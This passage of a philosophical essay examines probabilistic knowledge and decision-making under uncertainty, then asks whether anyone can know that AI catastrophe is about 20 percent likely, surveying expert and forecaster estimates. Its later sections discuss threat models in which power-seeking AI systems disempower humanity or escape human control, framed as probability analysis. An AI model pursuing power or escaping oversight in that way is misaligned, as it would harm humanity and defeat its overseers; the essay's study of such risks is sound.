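More recent experiments suggest that the choice of words can also change what readers think of the evidence. The IPCC recommends negative terms such as "unlikely" for improbable outcomes, rather than positive ones such as "a small probability". In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) conclude that the negative terms might lead readers to doubt that good evidence and scientific agreement support a statement.

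This could mislead even a reader who gets the number right. The experts who went from 5 percent to 20 had found evidence for the event, but they could still correctly call it "unlikely". A reader who takes that word to mean that the evidence was against the event might lower her credence when she should raise it.

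## Acting on probabilities when the stakes are high

Someone who hears that a flood is 20 percent likely may have to decide whether to pay for sandbags. According to standard decision theory, she should weight the value of each possible outcome by her credence in it and choose the option with the highest expected value. This rule applies whether or not her credences amount to knowledge.

Hawthorne and Stanley (2008) point out in *Knowledge and Action* that people appeal to knowledge when they criticise each other's decisions. If John stops buying health insurance because he feels healthy, his mother can object that he doesn't know he won't fall ill. In another case, Hannah's husband goes missing in a war, and after five years she remarries because she reasonably believes he is dead. If he comes home, he can complain that she shouldn't have remarried without knowing he was dead, and he needn't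 accept her justified belief as an excuse.

Hawthorne and Stanley also describe a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a prize of $5,000, so each ticket is worth 50 cents on average. Someone offers you a cent for yours. You reason that your ticket will lose, so you should sell it, because a cent is better than nothing. This reasoning is absurd, even if the ticket does lose. They think the best explanation is that you didn't know it would lose. They propose that you should treat something as a reason for acting only if you know it.

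This rule is about reasons, so you can break it and still do the right thing. If someone offers you five dollars for a ticket worth two, you should sell, but "it will lose" is a bad reason to sell.

### What the umbrella carrier knows

People often act sensibly when they are unsure, and Hawthorne and Stanley credit Stephen Schiffer with a forceful objection based on this. Someone with a credence of 0.4 in rain can be right to carry an umbrella, but she doesn't know that it will rain, so it isn't clear what known reason she could have for carrying it.

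Hawthorne and Stanley reply that she can know that rain is likely enough, given everything she knows, to make an umbrella worth carrying. Similarly, if three of the five people a driver asks for directions to a restaurant tell him to go left, he can know that the restaurant is 0.6 likely to be on the left given what he knows. This is a fact about probability rather than about his own confidence, so he can know it even if he can't tell how confident he is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* notes that people may not be able to tell what their own credences are.

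Moss holds that the credence of 0.4 in rain can itself be knowledge, so it can be the umbrella carrier's reason without an additional fact about evidence. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Easwaran makes the same point with the example of a restaurant. If you know that the restaurant is probably to the left, walking right can be irrational, even though you know no ordinary fact that would explain why.

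The two accounts usually imply the same advice, but they differ about small children, who may not be able to think about what their evidence supports. Hawthorne and Stanley say that a child could act directly on the facts that make rain likely, such as the black clouds. But they also say that it is typically crucial to know *how* likely something is, and the clouds are a good reason to carry an umbrella only if they make rain likely enough. Moss can say that the child's degree of confidence is itself knowledge of how likely rain is.

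Moss and Hawthorne and Stanley also differ about luck. The man who ordered flies by mail knew what his letter said and roughly what it supported, so Hawthorne and Stanley can say that he had a good reason to rely on it. Moss has to say that he had no good reason to, because he got an honest letter only by chance. She could add that he had a good excuse, as Hawthorne and Stanley say about people who act on justified beliefs that aren't knowledge.

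Jonathan Weisberg offers a third option for people whose credences aren't knowledge. On his view, the umbrella carrier has to know only that it may rain, and her credence determines how much weight she gives to that possibility. Such a reason is easy to know, but the view seems to let the forecaster who had a dream give rain as much weight as the one who studied the charts.

### The genie's bet

Weatherson (2012), in *Knowledge, Bets and Interests*, uses a story about a genie to argue that what you know depends on which choices you face. Barry is at home when he hears music from the park and recognises one of his favourite musicians, Beth. He is about to hurry out to see her when a genie appears and offers him a bet. Barry will win $10 if the musician is Beth, but suffer a thousand years of torture if it is anyone else.

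Barry obviously shouldn't take the bet. But Weatherson also thinks that when we set out someone's options, we should leave out exactly the possibilities that the person knows are not actual. Barry seemed to know that the musician was Beth, so we should leave out the possibility that it is someone else. Then the bet pays $10, refusing it pays nothing, and he should accept.

Weatherson sees three ways out:

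- Barry never knew that the musician was Beth.
- He did know, but the genie's offer destroyed his knowledge.
- We should sometimes consider possibilities that a person knows not to be actual.

He rejects the first because a similar argument would show that people know almost nothing. He rejects the third because it leaves us without a good rule for which possibilities to consider. So he accepts that the offer destroyed Barry's knowledge. Philosophers call this kind of view "pragmatic encroachment".

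Moss can explain the case without saying that Barry lost any knowledge. Suppose he knows throughout that Beth is at least 0.8 likely to be outside. Whether this is enough depends on what he is deciding (the values are invented):

| Decision | Value if it is Beth | Value if it isn't | Worth it if the probability of Beth is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Going outside to see her | 10 | −5 | 0.33 |
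| Taking the genie's bet | 1 | −9,999 | 0.9999 |

Barry knows enough to go outside but not enough to take the bet, because he never knew that Beth was at least 0.9999 likely to be there. The genie has only given him a decision that requires more knowledge than he had.

On Moss's account, Barry strictly knew that the musician was Beth only if he could rule out every possibility in which it was someone else, and he probably couldn't. So Moss seems to accept the first way out, which Weatherson calls a form of scepticism. Her version is much milder than most, because Barry keeps a great deal of probabilistic knowledge. She can also say that "Barry knows it's Beth" was acceptable as loose speech until the genie made small probabilities matter. Her scepticism is still a drawback for anyone who thinks that people strictly know many ordinary facts.

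Weatherson's solution has its own drawbacks. According to *Defending Interest Relative Invariantism* (Weatherson 2011), long odds threaten knowledge even when little is at stake. Zeno is walking to a bookshop and is justified in being about 95 percent confident of its location. Checking would take a one-dollar call to directory assistance, so he doesn't bother. In a second version, his new phone has a map he can check with a few clicks. According to Weatherson, Zeno knows where the shop is in the first version but not in the second, because walking on without looking at the map is now a bad bet.

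It is strange that Zeno could lose this knowledge by getting a better phone. On Moss's approach, he can know in both versions that the shop is about 0.95 likely to be where he thinks it is. Suppose he would lose 100 by going to the wrong corner, 10 by making the phone call, and 1 by using the map. If he doesn't check, his expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so he should use the map but shouldn't make the call.

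Weatherson also discusses an experiment by Adam Feltz and Chris Zarpentine on whether ordinary people think someone can lose knowledge when the stakes rise. A truck driver comes to a rickety bridge that 15 other trucks have crossed safely, and thinks he knows his own truck will make it. When the bridge was over a thousand-foot drop, 36 percent of participants said he didn't know this, compared with 27 percent when it was over a three-foot ditch. The difference wasn't statistically significant. This result seems to fit Moss's explanation slightly better than Weatherson's. But Weatherson replies that his view makes no clear prediction about this case, because the story doesn't specify what the driver would lose by taking another route, and the 15 safe crossings are strong evidence that the bridge will hold.

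### Two norms and a choice of rules

Pettigrew sets out two norms that Moss proposes for action. One, her norm for reasons, is that your credences can give you a reason for a choice only if they are knowledge.

Her norm for decisions starts with the strongest probabilistic content you know, which is a set of probability functions. You may choose an option if and only if the correct decision theory for imprecise credences would allow it for someone whose imprecise credence is represented by exactly that set.

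The norm leaves open which decision theory is correct. Suppose sandbags cost 10 and would completely prevent flood damage of 100. If the probability of a flood is $p$, your expected loss without them is $100p$, so they are worth buying when

$$100p > 10, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.10$$

Now suppose you know only that the probability of a flood is between 0.05 and 0.35. Your expected loss without sandbags is then between 5 and 35. You should buy them if the probability is at the top of the range, but not if it is at the bottom.

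A permissive rule, which Pettigrew calls "liberal", allows any option that is best according to at least one probability function in the set. A strict rule, which he calls "conservative", allows only options that are best according to all of them. Another rule is to compare the worst expected results, which are a loss of 10 with sandbags and 35 without them, and choose the option whose worst result is better. The rules give this advice at two different prices:

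| Rule | Sandbags cost 10 | Sandbags cost 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permissive | You may buy them or not | Buy them |
| Strict | Neither option is allowed | Buy them |
| Worst case | Buy them | Buy them |

If sandbags cost 3, they are worth buying when the probability of a flood is above 0.03. Your whole range is above that, so the rules give the same answer, and you don't need to know the probability more exactly.

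At a price of 10, the permissive rule gives you no guidance, and the strict rule forbids both options even though you have to take one. The worst-case rule can make people spend more because they know less. Someone who knew only that the probability of a flood was between 0.05 and 0.60 would have to pay for sandbags at any price below 60.

Moss's norm also departs from standard decision theory when you have an exact credence that isn't knowledge. Suppose your credence in a flood is 0.22, but you know only that the probability is between 0.05 and 0.35. The standard theory requires you to buy sandbags at a price of 10, because you expect to lose 22 without them. On Moss's view, your credence of 0.22 can't be your reason for buying them, and if the permissive rule is correct, you may decline to buy them.

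Mueller and Ross have used cases where a credence only just supports one option, and doesn't seem safe, to argue against knowledge norms. If your credence in a flood were 0.101, the standard theory would still require you to buy the sandbags, whether or not you knew that a flood was more than 0.10 likely. Moss could answer that the permissive rule allows you to buy them, and that it hardly matters if you don't, because your expected loss is 10.1 without them and 10 with them. This is a reasonable reply about the decision, but it doesn't explain what your reason for buying them would be.

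### Deciding whether to become a parent

Moss uses these norms to defend one of the philosopher L. A. Paul's conclusions about life-changing choices. Paul argues that some people can't know how much they would value being a parent until they are one. They therefore can't calculate the expected value of adopting a child, though decision theory seems to require it.

Pettigrew replies that they can treat this value as one more thing they are uncertain about. Suppose 10 percent of parents give parenthood a value of 10, 60 percent give it 3, and 30 percent give it −12. Someone who used these frequencies as her credences, and was sure that her application would succeed, would give adoption an expected value of

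$$0.1 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 3 + 0.3 \times (-12) = -0.8$$

If she assigns a value of 0 to not adopting, she shouldn't apply. But perhaps among parents with as much family support as she has, the shares are 20, 60 and 20 percent. With these invented figures, adopting would have an expected value of 1.4, so she should apply.

Paul thinks people who make such a decision by consulting statistics about others become alienated from it. Moss objects that the applicant can't rule out rival reference classes like this one, so her credences aren't knowledge and can't give her a reason to apply or not.

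As with the death rates, Pettigrew thinks the real problem is a lack of justification, which the applicant can fix by averaging over the groups. Once she has done so, he sees no further obstacle to her acting on her credences.

This explains the applicant's mistake well, but it doesn't show that justification is always enough. Suppose a doctor relies on a laboratory's report about a drug. The report is honest but, unknown to her, the laboratory invents most of its results. Her credence is justified. But if the patient found out about the laboratory, he could complain that she gave him the drug without knowing that it was likely to work, much as Hannah's husband complained about her remarriage. We would probably excuse the doctor, but we might agree that she had fallen short of a standard.

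Pettigrew's complaint that Moss's standard is too demanding also applies to medicine. In one of his examples, a treatment cured 98 percent of patients in a trial and made the other 2 percent much worse. The illness is serious, so by Moss's standard the doctor has to consider groups of patients in which the treatment might work less well. She can't rule them out, so she can't use her credence of 0.98 as a reason.

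Moss could reply that the doctor may still know that the treatment is at least 0.7 likely to work, which might be enough to justify using it. This is a good reply if the doctor can ignore the possibility that her patient belongs to a group in which the treatment usually fails. But if the high stakes make that possibility relevant, she might not know that the treatment is at least 0.7 likely to work either.

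This use of stakes is also hard to reconcile with Moss's treatment of Barry. As Pettigrew describes her view, statistics about other people's tastes can give you knowledge when you are choosing between Marmite and Vegemite, because the low stakes don't make other groups relevant, but high stakes do make them relevant when you are deciding whether to adopt. But then the threat of torture might make it relevant that Barry could be bad at recognising music through a window, and he would no longer know even that Beth was 0.8 likely to be outside.

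Pettigrew considers the reply that knowledge is an ideal, and that people who fall short of it aren't always to blame. He answers that knowledge isn't always the best thing to seek. Suppose you should take an umbrella if rain is more than 40 percent likely, and you justifiably believe that it is at least 50 percent likely. Some new evidence could turn this belief into knowledge. Other evidence could justify believing that rain is at least 90 percent likely, without letting you know it. It isn't obvious that you should prefer the first.

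That seems right, but it isn't a strong objection to a rule about which reasons you may act on. A rule that only licensed drivers may drive doesn't imply that a licence is always more useful than another driving lesson.

Pettigrew argues that Moss's norm for decisions may make no difference to what people are allowed to do, because the credences you are justified in adopting will often be exactly those in the range you know. If you know that the probability of a flood is between 0.05 and 0.35, you could adopt a credence of 0.06 and refuse to pay 10 for sandbags, or adopt 0.22 and buy them, and the permissive rule also allows both choices.

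This is true of a single choice, but a series of choices can be different. Suppose you have nothing to lose from a flood, and two people offer you tickets, one after the other:

- The first costs 10 and pays 100 if there is a flood, so it is worth buying if a flood is more than 0.10 likely.
- The second costs 80 and pays 100 if there is no flood, so it is worth buying if a flood is less than 0.20 likely.

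Every probability is either above 0.10 or below 0.20, so anyone who adopts an exact credence and sticks to it will buy at least one ticket. If you apply the permissive rule to each offer separately, you may refuse both. The worst-case rule requires you to refuse both. Yet the two tickets together would have cost 90 and paid 100 whatever happened. Adam Elga has used pairs of bets like this to argue that credences should be precise. Moss must either adopt a rule that applies to the offers together or accept that people may pass up a guaranteed profit.

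### Knowledge in explanations of action

Pavese thinks that knowledge also helps to explain what people do intentionally, whether or not they ought to do it. In one of her examples, Cindy believes that someone has rigged a lottery in her favour and that the shop will hand her the winning ticket. Nobody has rigged it, but the ticket wins by luck. Cindy's belief that she will win by buying this ticket is justified and true, but she doesn't win intentionally. Pavese thinks this is because Cindy doesn't *know* that she will win by buying it.

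This explanation faces a problem because people can do things intentionally while doubting that they will succeed. Suppose a woman's paralysed arm has healed but she doesn't quite believe it, and she tries to clench her fist. If she succeeds, she seems to have done it intentionally. Or suppose two basketball players, John and Emma, have the same record and evidence, but John fully believes his next shot will go in and Emma is slightly less confident. If both score, it would be odd to say that only John scored intentionally.

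Pavese can use probabilistic knowledge to say that Emma's credence is knowledge too. She proposes that when you do something intentionally, there is some method that you know gives you a good enough chance of success. The chance required varies with the task, since a baseball player who fails 19 times out of 20 can still hit the ball intentionally on the twentieth. The proposal also covers an archer whose shot hits the target although a gust of wind could easily have blown it off course. His belief that the arrow is likely to hit in normal conditions can be safe even though his belief that it will hit isn't.

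But like the baseball player, someone who buys one of the 20 tickets in a fair raffle can know that her chance of success is 1 in 20, and she doesn't win intentionally if her ticket comes up. This is consistent with Pavese's proposal, which gives only a requirement for intentional action. Since both know their chances equally well, the example suggests that only the player succeeds intentionally because of the player's skill or control.

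Pavese herself raises two problems. First, good explanations should still hold if circumstances change slightly, so the beliefs they rely on have to be safe, and it isn't clear that probabilistic beliefs can be safe in this way. Second, she wanted an account that explains why people succeed, because belief and desire already explain why they try, but she worries that probabilistic knowledge explains only why a success was likely. The baseball player's knowledge that he has a 1 in 20 chance may help explain why he swings, but he would have known the same thing if he had missed.

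## Could anyone know that AI catastrophe is about 20 percent likely?

Two well-known figures in AI have given estimates close to the speaker's 20 percent. In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio spoke of a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes both remarks as evidence of broad agreement that the danger is serious. But neither man specifies an event or a date in these remarks, so it is hard to tell whether they have similar credences in the same thing.

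Statements from 2026 are just as hard to compare. According to the notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) that the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which could happen without extinction.

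The word "catastrophe" can also cover much smaller events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Their estimates also depended on assumptions about policy. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10 percent likely to produce such an outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual, but only five if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions.

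For the rest of this section, "catastrophe" means that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, before 2100. The claim to test is that catastrophe is between 15 and 25 percent likely, given whatever policies people actually adopt.

### Published estimates

The definition's wording comes from a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023. They asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without setting a date. Kauk (2026) put the same question to 241 AI models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

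The Forecasting Research Institute has asked about related events twice. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to change each other's minds. In May and June 2026, it questioned its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel as having 339 experts. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate results for a scenario where AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and one where progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans.

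| Who answered | Event | By when | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2%, middle 90% from 0 to 70% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | Median 3%, middle half from 0.25 to 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38%, three quarters at 1% or less |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Median 2% |
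| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Median 10% |
| 241 AI models, 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | Median 10%, middle 90% from 3.5 to 15.8% |

Many people have answered 20 percent or more, but none of these groups has a median that high. The researchers' mean is three times their median because a minority gave very high numbers. Even if progress is rapid, the median LEAP expert gives only 10 percent, but that estimate is for AI killing a tenth of humanity. That isn't extinction, and AI could permanently disempower people without killing that many.

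To combine the two LEAP figures, we would need to weight them by how likely each scenario is. An earlier report on the panel gave the rapid scenario 23 percent, but this was the experts' prediction of what share of the panel would say that the rapid scenario fitted the state of AI best, not the probability of the scenario itself. *Introducing LEAP* records that a critic pointed this out and that the institute corrected the wording.

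Answers also depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues used several versions, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4 percent for extinction within 100 years. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that the share of researchers who gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 37.8 to 51.4 percent. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, called the answers consistent in a post quoted by DailyAI. That is fair if it means that many researchers take the risk seriously, but a gap of nearly 14 points is large for anyone who wants to estimate the risk to within 10 points.

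*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard that used an adapted version of the question. It added a remark about "unimpeded" development and gave respondents ranges to choose from instead of a blank space. The mean answer was 50.5 percent. The wording may partly explain this figure, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and AI had improved a great deal since 2023.

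*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle 2026) reports on a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could hold that view with a credence in catastrophe of 3 percent or 50 percent, so this finding doesn't show how likely the researchers think catastrophe is.

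### What the estimates rest on

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made one of the best-known attempts to derive a probability from an argument. He divided the path to catastrophe before 2070 into six steps and estimated how likely each was if the earlier ones had happened. The table compares his figures with those of two invented readers, one more doubtful and one more worried.

| Step | Carlsmith | Doubtful reader | Worried reader |
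| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People can build AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% | 50% | 90% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 25% | 60% |
| Some systems seek power in very damaging ways | 65% | 50% | 75% |
| They end up disempowering humanity | 40% | 25% | 60% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 95% |
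| All six | 5% | 1% | 21% |

Neither reader differs from Carlsmith by more than 25 points on any step, yet their conclusions differ by a factor of about twenty. Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10 percent. *Existential risk from AI survey results* also notes that his estimate covers only one type of scenario, so the total for all scenarios should be higher.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates uses an argument of this kind but emphasises how uncertain the inputs are. His best estimate for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6 percent, and he thinks the risk is more likely than not below 3 percent. Commenters in *Dissolving AI Risk* dispute how he averages.

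The choice of average can make a big difference. Suppose you think the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 40 percent. The ordinary average is about 20 percent, but the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is 2 percent. Your credence in a catastrophe should be the ordinary average, because half the time you would be facing the larger risk. So you can be about 20 percent confident of a catastrophe while thinking there is an even chance that the risk is tiny.

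Past frequencies are little help in estimating the risk. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that a trend line through deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but it would describe present technology, and people are worried about future technology.

That leaves judgment, which most published figures seem to be based on. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 a 5 percent probability in March 2026, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI. The philosopher Toby Ord put AI's contribution at about 10 points. Neither estimate comes from a formula that someone else could check.

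### Whether such numbers should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore these estimates. They say that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways: from past cases, from a theory, or from her own judgment backed by a track record. Insurers can use past accidents, and astronomers can combine a theory of impacts with data on thousands of small asteroids. For AI catastrophe, they find no comparable cases and no theory. They also read the reasons that participants in the 2022 tournament wrote down, and found mostly the same speculation that ordinary people engage in.

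They also argue that no track record could help, because someone could exaggerate tiny risks for a lifetime without anyone noticing. In their calculation, two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. It would take about a hundred million questions to show that the other is better using a logarithmic score, and about a trillion using the Brier score.

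This argument is strong when the choice is between 1 percent and one in a million, but much weaker for 20 percent. If the lowest figure the forecaster ever gave were 20 percent instead of 1, the same formula would require only about 600 questions for the logarithmic score and 16,000 for the Brier score. When one forecaster says 20 percent and another says 5 on the same questions, a hundred outcomes can show which of them is more accurate. The main obstacle is their other point, that success on ordinary questions may not carry over to predicting catastrophe. They give the example of a brilliant election forecaster who announces that aliens will land within a year. Her record on elections is not a good reason to believe her about aliens.

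Several people have replied:

- *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, says that probabilities make people accountable for their forecasts and can sit alongside scenarios and verbal predictions.
- Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode, accuses the essay of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology.
- A reader of the essay observed that uncertainty cuts both ways. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is unclear how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

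The charge about Bayesian epistemology seems mistaken. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but deny that these particular probabilities have enough support. The coherent forecaster who had a dream shows that a credence can obey every Bayesian rule and still have no support. The reader's objection is better, because it shows that the essay's policy advice depends on an estimate of some kind.

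Their standard for policy also differs from a standard for knowledge. They want officials to be able to justify a burdensome restriction to the people it affects. A person can know something she can't justify to a sceptical public, so their policy standard could be right even if somebody did know the probability of catastrophe.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, takes a position between the two sides. He agrees that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic risk from AI, and grants that expert guesses may be the best evidence available. But he thinks policymakers should use other tools for handling uncertainty as well as probability estimates. This fits with the idea that an honest opinion about the risk might be imprecise.

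### Forecasters' record on AI

Narayanan and Kapoor do think that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, and that success with them is evidence of skill. In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of such forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

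Some of the errors were large. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to first solve an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

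Forecasts that sounded extreme have done fairly well. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very fast progress and found that actual progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted, an estimate they later revised to about 75 percent.

All this weakens one piece of advice in the 2024 essay. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who takes the tournament figures seriously should prefer the superforecasters' estimates to the AI experts', because trained forecasters usually beat specialists. But they haven't beaten specialists at predicting AI progress, and the superforecasters' very low estimate of extinction risk may partly reflect an expectation that AI would improve slowly.

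But the speed of AI progress is only part of the question. In Carlsmith's argument, it mainly affects the first step, and raising that step from 65 percent to 100 while keeping the others fixed raises the total from 5 percent to about 8. The effect is larger in the LEAP figures, where the median estimate for 2100 rises from 2 percent with slow progress to 10 percent with rapid progress. Both results are still below 15 percent. To justify a higher estimate, a forecaster also has to be right about whether people can control advanced AI and whether they will react in time, and success at predicting mathematics scores is weak evidence of that.

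The successes and failures of forecasts also aren't independent. When AI improves faster than expected, many forecasts go wrong together, so twenty misses in the same direction may provide little more evidence than a few would.

### Testing "between 15 and 25 percent"

Suppose the speaker has read the arguments carefully and thinks catastrophe is between 15 and 25 percent likely. On Moss's view, we can call her belief true only if our own credence falls within that range. The median superforecaster of 2022 would have to call it false, and so would anyone who thinks catastrophe is 50 percent likely. Waiting won't settle the argument in her favour, because anyone who learns the outcome will have a credence of 0 or 1 and will also have to call her belief false.

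Her belief also has to be safe from luck. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the AI safety community as an echo chamber where a high estimate can signal commitment. If both are right, people's estimates depend heavily on whom they work with. With different colleagues, the speaker might have reasoned just as carefully and reached an estimate of 2 percent or 50 percent.

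She could answer that different colleagues would have given her different evidence, just as different charts might have made rain 0.24 likely instead of 0.22. That answer works if the colleagues would have told her something new about AI. But much of the difference in her estimate would probably come from which arguments she happened to find persuasive, and that has no effect on how dangerous AI is. So she could easily have used the same method and been wrong.

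Rival reference classes are an even clearer problem. Suppose she compares AI with three things: new technologies in general, which she thinks suggest a risk of 1 percent; a more capable species displacing a less capable one, which suggests 50 percent; and complex systems failing in new conditions, which suggest 10 percent. If she gives these comparisons weights of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15, she gets

$$0.50 \times 1\% + 0.35 \times 50\% + 0.15 \times 10\% = 19.5\%$$

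If she changes the weights to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, she gets 9.7 percent. She needs the weights before she can use Pettigrew's method of averaging, and neither the method nor any data supplies them.

The range is also only 10 points wide. The best forecasters in the geopolitical tournaments could distinguish probabilities about 9 points apart, on questions that closed within months. The speaker would have to do about as well on a question about the rest of the century. If the right figure is 20 percent and she can judge it only to within 10 points, she knows only that it is between 10 and 30 percent.

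She can't learn the probability from experts who disagree if she can't tell which of them knows it. In the tournament, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, few people changed their minds even though they could earn money by persuading others. If one expert says 20 percent and another says 0.38 percent, at most one of them knows the probability. Combining their answers doesn't settle the question, because averaging them gives about 10 percent and taking the geometric mean of their odds gives about 3 percent.

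The 241 AI models agree closely, but Kauk thinks their answers probably aren't independent judgments. In 18 percent of their explanations, they referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and published estimates may be in their training data. If the models are repeating the same sources, a hearer should count their answers roughly once, as with two experts who have read the same report. More expensive models did give higher answers, rising from about 7 percent to 13, but it isn't clear why. In any case, the models agree on a figure outside the speaker's range.

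So it is very doubtful that anyone now knows that AI catastrophe is between 15 and 25 percent likely. The main theories get there in different ways:

- **Moss's view** allows such knowledge in principle, without requiring a fact about chance or evidence. The speaker lacks it because her method could easily have misled her and she can't rule out the rival figures.
- **An evidential account** asks whether the evidence supports a figure in this range. It may not support any range so narrow. Even if it does, a person who can see only roughly what her evidence supports won't know that it does.
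- **A chance account** asks for the present chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure. If the laws of nature are deterministic, it may already be 0 or 1.
- **An accuracy-only account** says that no credence of this kind is knowledge. It treats 20 percent as a forecast and asks how accurate we can expect it to be, and the available track records say little about that.

A credence of 20 percent could still be rational. Even on the chance account, the speaker could reasonably hold it while being sure that the chance isn't 0.20, like the physicist who couldn't remember which kind of atom she had ordered.

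### "At least 1 percent"

People who speak publicly about the risk often give only a lower limit. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, for instance, has said there is at least a 10 percent chance of AI leading to human extinction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. A lower limit of 1 percent is easier to know, because someone whose estimate of 20 percent was ten times too high would still be right that the probability is at least 1 percent.

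Different methods also give figures above 1 percent. Bates's calculation gives 1.6 percent, Metaculus users attribute about 3 percentage points to AI, and the median LEAP expert gives mass death a 2 percent chance even if progress is slow. Someone who gave every step of Carlsmith's argument the same probability would have to put it below about 46 percent to get a total under 1 percent. So a person who thinks catastrophe is less than 1 percent likely needs to be fairly confident that at least one step will fail.

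Some people put the risk far below 20 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* includes a scenario, which it associates with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, where people won't build unfriendly AI and the risk is below 0.01 percent. The median superforecaster in 2022 also put the risk under 1 percent. The argument about track records applies fully to estimates this low, since no realistic record could show that someone who says 1 percent is more reliable than someone who says one in a million. Anyone who gives such an estimate has to rely on the arguments about the risk itself.

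On Moss's view, whether she knows that the risk is at least 1 percent therefore depends on whether she can rule out that some step will almost certainly fail. She has a reasonable case that she can, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated what AI would be able to do, and a proof that people will keep it under control would have to cover systems that don't exist yet. An evidential account can reach the same conclusion, because the evidence could support at least 1 percent without supporting any exact number. That conclusion is harder to reach on a chance account, because she can't rule out that the future is already settled and there will be no catastrophe, in which case the chance is 0. On an accuracy-only account, she again has no knowledge, but a credence above 1 percent can still count as better supported than a credence of one in a million.

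Knowing the lower limit could matter a great deal in practice, because a cheap enough precaution, like the sandbags, is worth taking even if the risk is only 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 1 percent risk would support drastic measures when billions of lives are at stake, so they want the estimate to rest on more than a guess.

Some of the missing evidence could arrive fairly soon. The median LEAP expert gives a 62 percent probability that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. If there is such an event, the experts give a one-in-four chance that it will happen by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. Multiplying each by 62 percent gives about 16 percent by 2031 and 31 percent by 2035. Forecasters expect cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure to be the most common causes, so even a correct forecast would be only weak evidence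 about the risk of losing control of AI altogether.

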